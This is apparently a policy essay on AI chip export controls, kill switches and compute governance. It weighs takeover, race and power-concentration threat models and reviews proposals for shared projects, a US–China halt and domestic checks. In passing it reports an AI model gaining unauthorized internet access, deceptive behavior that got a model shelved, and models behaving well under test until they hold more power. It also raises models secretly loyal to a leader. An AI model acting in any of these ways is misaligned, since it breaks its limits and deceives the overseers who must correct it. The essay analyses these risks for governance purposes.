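Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the FlexHEG design and having inspectors examine a random sample of finished chips in great detail. If inspectors checked one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and a 95 percent chance if 3,000 had been altered. Sampling would not reveal a weakness in the published design. Some experts suspect that the US National Security Agency has put such weaknesses into encryption standards, so Aarne and Petrie think rival states may insist on designing the system together.

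In its 2025 statement, Nvidia distinguished kill switches from optional software that the user controls. Its Fleet Intelligence tool has since become mandatory for foreign companies that rent out its chips, and Nvidia will also inspect sites in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the tool helps "detect and prevent chip smuggling" and promised to share information with the US government. This does not contradict Nvidia's denial about kill switches, because a tool can monitor a chip without being able to stop it. But foreign cloud companies now have less control over the monitoring than the 2025 statement implied, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

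### What happened when foreign users feared a cutoff

In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole and had been in contact with the court about disconnecting him. It isn't clear from the public record who made the final decision. Still, American sanctions had cut off a foreign official without any switch built into his computer.

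The war in Ukraine is a more complicated case. Many Ukrainian units communicate through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack in 2022. Isaacson soon corrected this, saying that coverage there had already been off and that Musk had refused a request to turn it on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a separate shutdown in 2022 that affected Ukrainian troops around Kherson. SpaceX disputed the report.

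A Starlink cutoff has also worked as intended. In February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began allowing only registered terminals to work in Ukraine, which cut off many terminals that Russian forces had obtained through other countries. Offline licensing would cut off smuggled chips in much the same way.

After the United States paused military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, European politicians asked whether it could disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold their countries. The Pentagon's F-35 office said the aircraft had no kill switch, and there is no public evidence of one or of any shutdown. However, the jets need American spare parts, software and data about enemy defenses, so a fleet would gradually become less useful without American support. The United States removed Turkey from the program in 2019, after Turkey bought a Russian air defense system, and withheld the jets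 Turkey had ordered.

These cases suggest that a government can gain leverage from ordinary goods and services such as email accounts, satellite coverage and spare parts. AI chips with expiring licenses would give it more leverage, because a data center without licenses would stop within days, while an air force without spare parts might keep flying for months.

### Whether the threat would last

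Some customers have looked for alternatives. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German-backed open-source system, and Spain ruled out buying the F-35. But Ukraine kept using Starlink because nothing else could do the same job at that scale, and Britain and Belgium decided to buy more F-35s.

Chip buyers would at first be in a position like Ukraine's, because Huawei produces far too little computing power to replace Nvidia for many customers soon. Buyers could keep older chips that have no locks and run open-weight models on them, but they would fall behind in computing power.

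The leverage would shrink as buyers found other suppliers. Suppose a country whose chips all had locks doubled its computing power every year by buying only chips without them. The locked chips would make up half of its total after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. An American government would therefore have perhaps two or three years in which a shutdown could do severe damage, if another supplier could meet the demand. If none could, the leverage would last longer.

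Threatening to switch chips off would speed up the search for other suppliers, and installing the switch might do so even without a threat. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives one party this much leverage. The United States could slow the move to other suppliers by persuading other chipmaking countries to require the same switch, but it has little influence over what Huawei builds.

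## Why different threat models give opposite verdicts on the same controls

A government that can switch off chips could use that power to stop a dangerous training run or to cripple an opponent. People weigh these two uses differently depending on which catastrophe they fear. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misaligned AI, human misuse, careless organizations and competition need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards. A chip rule that reduces one danger may therefore increase another.

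### One rule, five verdicts

Suppose a chip rule leaves three frontier developers instead of ten. The table gives the verdict each threat model supports on its own.

| Threat model | Main mechanism | Verdict on the rule | Fact that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | Each developer is another possible source of an uncontrollable system | For | Other developers' AI could contain a rogue system in time |
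| Multipolar race | Close rivals push one another to cut safety | Weakly for | The three that remain are more evenly matched than the leaders were before |
| War between states | A state without a frontier developer fears its rival's lead | Against, if all three are in one country | The excluded state trusts its nuclear deterrent |
| Power concentration | Fewer independent developers can expose or resist an abuse | Against | Courts and legislatures can restrain three developers but not ten |
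| Misuse by many actors | Fewer developers can release a dangerous model | Weakly for | Wide access helps defenders more than attackers |

The verdict on AI takeover depends on how quickly a rogue system could seize control. If it could do so within days, the other seven developers could do little to help, and each would add another chance of an accident. If it needed years, their staff and AI systems might detect the danger and contain it.

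The verdict on racing is weak because, in models of AI races, the gap between the leaders often matters more than the number of competitors. The verdict on war depends on where the three developers are. China would have much less to fear from a rule that left one of them in China, but the United States probably wouldn't design its export controls that way.

By reducing the number of frontier developers, chip controls mostly delay misuse. If each developer independently had a 10 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of publishing a dangerous open-weight model, the chance of at least one such release in the first year would be 65 percent with ten developers and 27 percent with three. With three, the cumulative chance would reach 65 percent after a little more than three years.

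### A small model of the number of developers

The conflict between accidents and concentrated power fits into one formula. Suppose each of *n* developers independently causes a disaster with probability *p*, and the chance that one of them seizes power unopposed is *s*/*n*. Adding the two risks gives

total = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *s*/*n*

The first risk grows with the number of developers and the second shrinks. The table shows the total for two sets of illustrative figures:

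| Developers | *p* = 0.02, *s* = 0.30 | *p* = 0.10, *s* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 66.1% |

The total is lowest with four developers in the first case and with one in the second. When *p* is small, the best number is close to the square root of *s*/*p*, so it depends on the ratio of the two risks rather than their size. Two people who accept the same formula could still want very different chip rules if they estimate that ratio differently.

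Real developers differ in how careful they are, so a rule that removed seven careful companies and kept three reckless ones could increase the danger. Their risks are also linked. In the extreme case where all developers share the same flaws and fail together, the chance of a disaster stays at *p* however many there are. With the first set of figures, the total risk would then be 12 percent for three developers and 5 percent for ten, so having more developers would always be safer.

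The formula also treats the developers as independent checks on one another. If one government could direct all three, they would count as a single developer in the second term but still as three possible sources of an accident. The total in the first case would then be 35.9 percent, higher than for any number of developers in the table. This matters for American chip controls because the companies they favor are all subject to American law.

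The total doesn't include the risk of war. In the first case, going from ten developers to three lowers the total by 5.4 percentage points. If the rule raised the chance of an equally terrible war by more than that, it would do more harm than good.

### What supporters of the controls assume

Dario Amodei wants to deny chips to autocracies, but he also warns about the power of companies like his own. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and finally AI companies.

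He argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against AI-run weapons, surveillance and propaganda. Because a lead in AI could also compound, he opposes selling China any chips, chipmaking machines or data centers. He thinks China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period will probably fall within those years.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the group's standards. He adds that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. To limit governments, he suggests that a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. He would also give anyone facing government legal action access to AI at least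 as capable as the government's.

Amodei's position assumes that democracies can build such checks before their own leaders or companies abuse the chips. The timing looks unfavorable because the administration can tighten export controls quickly, while most of his proposed checks need legislation, which he describes as very slow. His argument about foreign threats also applies at home. If only powerful AI can counter powerful AI, citizens, courts and smaller allies need access to it too.

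Peter Barnett supports concentration for another reason, to preserve governments' option of halting AI development. He argues that a halt is feasible only before someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because running it afterward would take only a few chips. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no developer can prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy.

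He would therefore limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centers that governments can monitor. He also wants chipmaking to remain concentrated. These measures would reduce the number of chip owners without necessarily reducing the number of developers. Ten developers could rent from three owners, for example, but those owners could cut off any of the ten.

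Barnett's case depends on which mistakes people can undo. He classifies the political influence of AI companies as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Given that ranking, accepting some concentration now makes sense. But if a company or government gained power that nobody could check, its influence would no longer be reversible. The people able to order a halt might then be the ones who gained most from continuing. Barnett does warn that AI companies will lobby against restraint and may use their own systems to sway the public.

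### What critics of restriction assume

Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restriction would itself create a dangerous imbalance of power. He reasons that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so a safety rule would let the public use only a limited service while a few insiders kept the full model. Anyone who wanted power would then try to join those insiders, bribe them or steal from them. He warns of a return to a feudal society in which compute is "owned by an elite few". Howard is arguing against licensing for developers, but the same reasoning applies to a chip rule that leaves only three developers.

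Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI and keep access to models open. He expects most people to use AI to create and protect, and thinks experts everywhere would find threats faster than a handful of companies could. This assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers. That is more plausible for software than for a contagious disease, because a company can patch software quickly.

He also assumes that developing a model harms nobody until someone puts it to use. The internal OpenAI model that gained unauthorized access to the internet is evidence against this. A rule covering only the products a company sells would not have applied to it.

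Another of Howard's arguments partly undermines his warning. He says governments can't enforce limits on training compute, because people could link their gaming computers over the internet to train a model. If he's right, the limits would fail to prevent misuse, but they would also concentrate less power than he fears.

Three years later, Howard was still worried about concentrated power. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that a leading laboratory that wants a slowdown should not use its best model for its own research, because doing so while blocking others would increase the imbalance of power. He would rather open up self-improving AI to everyone than slow it down.

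In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group export controls with licensing and bans on open-weight models as "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They agree that such policies might help contain a superintelligence, but argue that the policies would also concentrate the market and create single points of failure. They give the example of the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

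Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They expect organizations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that dangerous behavior shows up early. Early detection is less likely if a model can recognize a test and behave well until it has more power, but they see such deception as an engineering problem that developers can manage.

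They would also reject the probabilities in the small model. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure for the best number of developers, but it doesn't remove the need to choose a policy. They respond by favoring measures that help under either view, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also cautiously support wider access to open models, while conceding that it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

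They have since described chip export controls as "a modest intervention". Their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because public models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They want governments to prepare for that spread by, for example, screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their software.

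People can also oppose concentration without doubting the catastrophic risks. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but he calls the instinct to centralize access one of the least examined assumptions in the debate. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies.

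### Should there be one Western project?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the risks of racing against those of concentrated power most fully in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They consider either merging all Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project or shutting down every project except the leading one.

Governments could use chips to bring about such a merger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led alliance build frontier AI together and get first claim on most advanced chips. It acknowledges that this could cut the number of frontier projects from about four to one, but adds that rising costs are already concentrating development.

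Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen its lead and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own developers in response, and bureaucracy might slow the Western project. Leaders who had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

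A single project would also have mixed effects on security. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and incentive to expose its wrongdoing. The public would probably get less access to advanced AI, because the project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals. It would also work more closely with the US government, which is led by one president. Officials could let many companies sell access to the project's models, or limit what the project may do, but a government can reverse such policies more easily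 than a company can ignore its competitors.

Hadshar and Davidson find it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

The paper's weakest step is its comparison of the risks. It expresses doubt that the risks of AI takeover and the spread of dangerous technology outweigh the risk of concentrated power, but acknowledges that it doesn't model the trade-off. It also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many other estimates.

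A higher estimate could reverse their conclusion. Suppose a merger added 3 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship and removed a tenth of the risk of AI takeover. If the takeover risk were 10 percent, the merger would remove only 1 point and do more harm than good, but at 50 percent it would remove 5 points and be worthwhile. It would also be worthwhile at 10 percent if it removed half the takeover risk.

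Hadshar and Davidson expect the reduction to be small, partly because they think the government could regulate and secure several companies well. Yet they doubt that anyone could reliably restrain a single project. Both tasks depend heavily on the same government, which they acknowledge would probably do both well or both badly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a single project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than the present arrangement.

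Their verdict on one project leaves open whether three developers are better than ten. In the first case of the small model, going from ten developers to three lowers the total risk from 21.3 to 15.9 percent, but going from three to one raises it to 32 percent. A person could consistently support a chip rule that left three independent developers and also oppose merging those three into one.

### Disagreements about facts

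Some of the disagreement is about takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could become the world's government in practice if progress is explosive enough.

A fast takeoff strengthens the arguments both for and against having fewer developers. Each additional developer would add more risk because others would have less time to contain a rogue system. But concentrating development in a small group would also be more dangerous, since whoever controlled an obedient system would gain a larger lead over everyone else. A fast takeoff therefore raises both *p* and *s*, and the best number of developers depends on which rises more.

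The difficulty of alignment has a clearer effect. If developers can't reliably make AI pursue the intended goals, *p* is high and each additional developer adds a lot of risk. If they can, accidents become less likely, and the main danger is what the owners order their AI to do. Better alignment therefore strengthens the case for more developers. The deceptive behavior that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests alignment is still unreliable, though the company caught the problem before release.

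People also disagree about the strength of institutions. Someone who expects courts, legislatures and armies to resist a leader with powerful AI will choose a low *s* and worry less about having three developers. Their resistance is hard to test in advance, because institutions that work today depend on people AI might replace. Governments could still learn something from smaller tests, such as whether an inspector can stop a release that a company or president wants.

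### Disagreements about values

Two people with the same forecasts could still disagree about whether a human dictatorship would be better than an AI takeover. One might prefer the dictatorship because people would probably survive, the ruler would share some human concerns, and a successor might be kinder. The other might reply that AI could make the dictatorship permanent, and that endless oppression could be as bad as extinction or worse.

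The best number of developers depends on how bad a seizure of power is judged to be relative to a disaster, which no evidence about AI could settle. With *p* at 0.02 and *s* at 0.30, the best number is four if the two are equally bad, two if a seizure is a quarter as bad, and eight if it is four times as bad.

Forethought asks a similar question about countries. Would it be better for the United States to have a higher chance of both beating China and becoming a dictatorship, or a lower chance of both? An official who finds defeat by a rival intolerable may accept enormous risks to avoid it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI.

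Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also note that some people consider extinction immeasurably bad because it would prevent all future lives. For those people, even a small reduction in extinction risk could justify restrictions that others would find illegitimate.

The same person can also fear both AI takeover and concentrated power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI takeover by default, according to a summary of his podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He gives a roughly 25 to 30 percent chance to a better future, in which countries use hardware to verify agreements on AI development. He also wants democratic processes to decide what values the most powerful AI systems should have, because a few of those systems could end up controlling nearly everything.

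## Proposals to keep chips traceable without concentrating power

Inspectors can trace chips more easily when the chips are in a few places, and chips kept together can still have many owners and users. Suppose ten data centers hold a million chips. One company could own all the chips, or fifty companies could each own some in every building, as tenants of shared data centers already do. Inspectors would have ten sites to visit either way, but a single owner could shut out every user, while each of the fifty could shut out only its own customers. If the single owner moved its chips to a thousand small buildings, inspectors would lose track of them more easily and the owner would be just as powerful.

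*Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three questions about AI itself: how many organizations develop models, how many offer them as a service, and who decides what tasks the models perform. The answers can differ because a few developers can license their models to many companies that run them on their own servers.

Most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centers, as Barnett points out, so governments could start tracing it without moving many chips. Small clusters are harder to trace. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming processors have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a government that wanted to monitor how every cluster of a few dozen AI chips was used would also have to watch people who buy gaming hardware.

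### Few sites, many users

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, treats cloud companies as a link between governments and AI developers. It gives them four roles, as listed in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As securers, they protect models from theft. As record keepers, they record who is using how many chips. As verifiers, they check what customers report about their work, and as enforcers, they suspend customers who break the rules. If most chips were in a few large data centers, a government could supervise the biggest training runs through a handful of companies, while thousands of customers rented chips.

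The US government's November 2026 rule on remote access already gives foreign data centers a reason to check who owns their customers.

Customers would depend on owners who could cut them off. Suppose three owners have 400,000 chips each. Ten developers rent 100,000 each, four of them from the first owner and three from each of the others. If the first owner evicted one developer, it could move to either of the other owners, which have 100,000 spare chips each. If the first owner evicted all four, two would be left without chips. If a government ordered all three owners to refuse a developer, the spare chips wouldn't help. Owners may also have a commercial reason to evict a customer that competes with them, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google.

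A law could make it harder to cut off a user's access to chips by requiring notice, an independent hearing and time to move a model elsewhere. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that a cloud company that enforces export controls could, under different governance, monitor a computing commons, a shared resource that its users help to run. Penalties would increase in steps, so a user would not lose all its chips for a first offense. The United States and European countries already run large public computing programs, but these are still far from letting users govern themselves.

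### One project, several governments

One kind of shared AI project is modeled on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but the most important decisions needed another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. If a dispute over matters such as the budget or launches lasted 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5 percent, and the Europeans could no longer block a decision. A later agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent.

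Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, applies this model to AI. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight would hold 15 percent between them. Votes would depend on equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four of the other eight founders could block them.

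The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves out the second condition. Companies and other new investors could buy 23 percent of the equity, but only countries would vote. If companies bought all 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the voting shares. Unless the treaty counted the nonvoting shares in the total, the United States could then make even major decisions by itself.

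The proposal would also put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of every encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it. This would protect a stored model better than a running one, because chips have to decrypt a model to use it. If American troops seized a data center where a model was already running, the allies would have to rely on the kill switches.

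Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, about twice as many as were used to train Grok 4. This would largely end the race among their companies. The project would also pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to gain a lead that would give it time to be cautious. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. China could join later, but if it refused, it would have a new reason to speed up its own AI development.

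The allies' influence might not last. Intelsat's founders promised to renegotiate their first agreement, and the AI treaty would similarly require a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States couldn't ignore its Intelsat partners because the satellite system needed ground stations in their countries. After AGI, the United States might need its allies much less. Allied governments would have more bargaining power if they settled their permanent rights before supplying the chips.

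In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a US-led partnership that would give allies fewer formal rights. Washington would probably make the decisions after informing or consulting them, and they could object or leave. Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 program, in which allies share the cost of the fighter jet. Turkey's removal from that program shows how weak an ally's position can be.

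The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, train its models on them, and sell the chips to licensed users when newer ones arrived. Private developers would not face a ban, but they might always be a generation behind. Because the main data centers would be in the United States, an ally that left would lose access to the newest systems. A threat to leave would still matter if it came from a country such as the Netherlands, which could also stop supplying chipmaking machines.

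Belfield concedes that the partnership would concentrate power, but he expects it to be less prone to misuse than a purely American project. A leader planning a surprise attack with AI would find it hard to hide the plan from several governments and companies. The partnership would offer less protection against a president who openly took over the data centers. Belfield considers a joint project with China infeasible and undesirable because of the risk of espionage. The partnership could therefore reduce racing among Western companies while giving China a larger and better-funded rival.

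*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes spreading ownership without creating an intergovernmental project. Companies would develop AGI under government rules and sell shares widely around the world. Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits, but the companies would still have to obey the government of the country where they operated.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes offering countries a share of AI's benefits in return for restraint. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered help with civilian nuclear energy. Member countries would commit to regulating dangerous AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI, and coordinating export controls so that other countries could not undermine the first two commitments.

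Members would negotiate common safety standards, and each would write them into its own law. International experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another. Members could expel a country that broke the rules, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models.

Expulsion would be a serious threat to a country that buys its chips abroad but a weak one to the United States. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain the most powerful members but leaves their design open. The international supply chain would be the best check if the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, but it would work slowly.

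Sharing the benefits is difficult too. Members could receive cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, or cash. A benefit that is easy to withdraw keeps the recipient dependent on the giver, but a country that receives chips or model parameters outright can leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe says members would need technical and political tools to solve this problem.

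Access to AI services can also help keep computing power concentrated. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States support useful AI applications partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. A country could get better hospitals and schools from these applications without gaining any influence over the companies that supply them.

Common standards would give governments less reason to weaken their safety rules to attract developers. The plan doesn't merge the developers, so they would still compete, and it would preserve more independent checks than a single project. Its weakness is that each government would police itself. O'Keefe acknowledges that a state may go easy on its leading companies for security reasons, and that regulating a government's own AI project would be harder still. He leaves open whether China should join, but says China would seriously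 weaken the agreement if it stayed out and built its own chip industry.

### A halt that both rivals can inspect

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the race altogether, possibly for decades. Its four authors, including Barnett, work at MIRI and believe developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence.

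The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of the number used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s are about as powerful as 48 high-end gaming processors, so the rule would also cover some clusters of consumer hardware.

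Under the agreement, owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they were, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into larger buildings and use them remotely. People could go on running existing models. The agreement would therefore reduce the number of sites much more than the number of owners or users.

The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council. The council would need consensus to act, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the system. Neither could change the rules alone, but the draft also requires consensus for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

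The two countries would also use their own spies and satellites to look for hidden projects. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and bar companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against them. If sanctions and other pressure failed, a member could use cyberattacks or military force against a forbidden project, which would carry the same dangers as sabotage.

Inspectors would need to account for nearly everything the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a record of its work and a verifier repeats part of that work in a facility that all sides trust. The aim is to show that any unaccounted chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

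A data center with 100,000 H100s has 240 million chip-hours available in 100 days. At a third of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 420,000 chip-hours, or less than 0.2 percent of the total. An operator who accounted for 99 percent of its chip time could still have hidden five such runs. Inspectors could make cheating harder by slowing the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

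Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central data centers, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. A successful halt would keep anyone from gaining a much more powerful model. But existing models and chips would remain in use, and a president who wanted to seize them would know where they were. Countries outside the executive council would have little say over any of this.

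### Limits inside the leading country

Domestic limits are meant to reduce the risk that a company or president seizes power at home, which an agreement between countries might not address. They could include caps on ownership, competition law, audits, whistleblower protections, and access to AI for courts and legislatures.

Capping each company's share of the world's AI computing power could spread ownership without moving any chips, because a company could sell part of a data center where it stands. Under a 10 percent cap, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to sell a combined 26 percent of the world's total, based on their holdings at the end of 2025. Each would still own almost twice as much as Chinese companies legally owned in total. The cap would need to count rented chips too, or a developer could get around it by renting from several owners. It might make American developers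 more evenly matched, which could increase the pressure to cut back on safety. It also wouldn't stop a president who could give orders to all the owners.

AI Now's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) includes antitrust among its policy responses to concentrated computing power. Competition law may not be enough to break up the largest chip owners, because ownership is only moderately concentrated by the index American authorities usually use. Those authorities could still investigate particular conduct, such as a cloud company refusing to serve a developer that competes with its own AI laboratory.

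In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose dividing power over AI much as a federal constitution divides government power. They note that regulators tend to focus on AI systems already in use, after developers have made the most important design choices. Audits for hidden loyalties in AI models would need to begin earlier, during training. Auditors would want to see the training data and a record of everyone who changed it, and they could use a competing developer's model to help search for them. Auditors should also answer to more than one branch of government, because a president who appointed all of them could have them ignore a model's loyalty to the president.

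Whistleblowers could report a plan that auditors missed. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers. The law defines those dangers mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, so it may not protect an engineer who reports that a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive. A broader law could cover that case explicitly.

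Courts and legislatures would also need their own AI to check a government or company that used AI heavily. One percent of the five hyperscalers' computing power at the end of 2025 equaled about 142,000 H100s. By the most cautious of the earlier estimates for AI workers, those chips could do the work of about 230,000 people. Congress would need models as good as the president's, and contracts with several suppliers so that no single company could cut off its access to AI.

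These measures would do little to slow a race with China. They could protect against a seizure of power more directly than an international project would, but only as long as officials and soldiers obeyed the courts.

### What exists and how much trust it needs

Renting computing power from large data centers is already normal, and antitrust law and some whistleblower protections are in force. No one has implemented the full Chips for Peace plan, either shared project, the agreement to halt training, a general cap on one company's share of AI chips, or mandatory audits for hidden loyalties.

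Diplomacy has moved slightly toward the international proposals. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Joining a framework is a much smaller step than accepting common safety rules or sharing control of chips. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed to set in November are also far from a joint limit on training.

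| Design | Who decides | What restrains the strongest member | Effect on a race | Protection against a seizure of power | Trust needed between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access from a few sites | Data center owners and their governments | Other suppliers and independent courts | Small, but supervision is easier | Weak if one government controls the owners | High if one side has to rent from the other |
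| Intelsat-style project | The United States, with allied votes on major decisions | Allied vetoes, kill switches and divided models | Ends most racing among members | Moderate, but there is only one project | Low if China stays out, high if it joins |
| Allied partnership | The United States | Allies' ability to object or leave | Reduces racing among Western companies | Weak | Low, because China is excluded |
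| Chips for Peace | Each government, under common standards | Allies' control of chip supplies | Discourages weak safety rules | Moderate, because several developers remain | Moderate if China joins |
| US–China halt | Both countries by consensus | Vetoes, inspections and intelligence | Stops it if verification works | Strong against new AI capabilities, weaker against misuse of existing ones | Little reliance on promises, but a great deal of access |
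| Domestic limits | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Divided ownership, audits and whistleblowers | Small | Strong while officials obey the law | None |

Domestic limits need the least trust between rivals, because the United States could adopt them whatever China did. The two Western projects could also begin without China's consent, but China would then have to trust a coalition that was trying to get decisively ahead of it.

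The agreement by Scher and colleagues relies least on promises of the designs that would bind both countries, because each side could check the other's data centers. Each would still have to trust that the other had no large hidden stock of chips. Military sites would be the hardest to check. The draft allows less intrusive inspections there, which would make countries more willing to sign the agreement but would also make it easier to violate.
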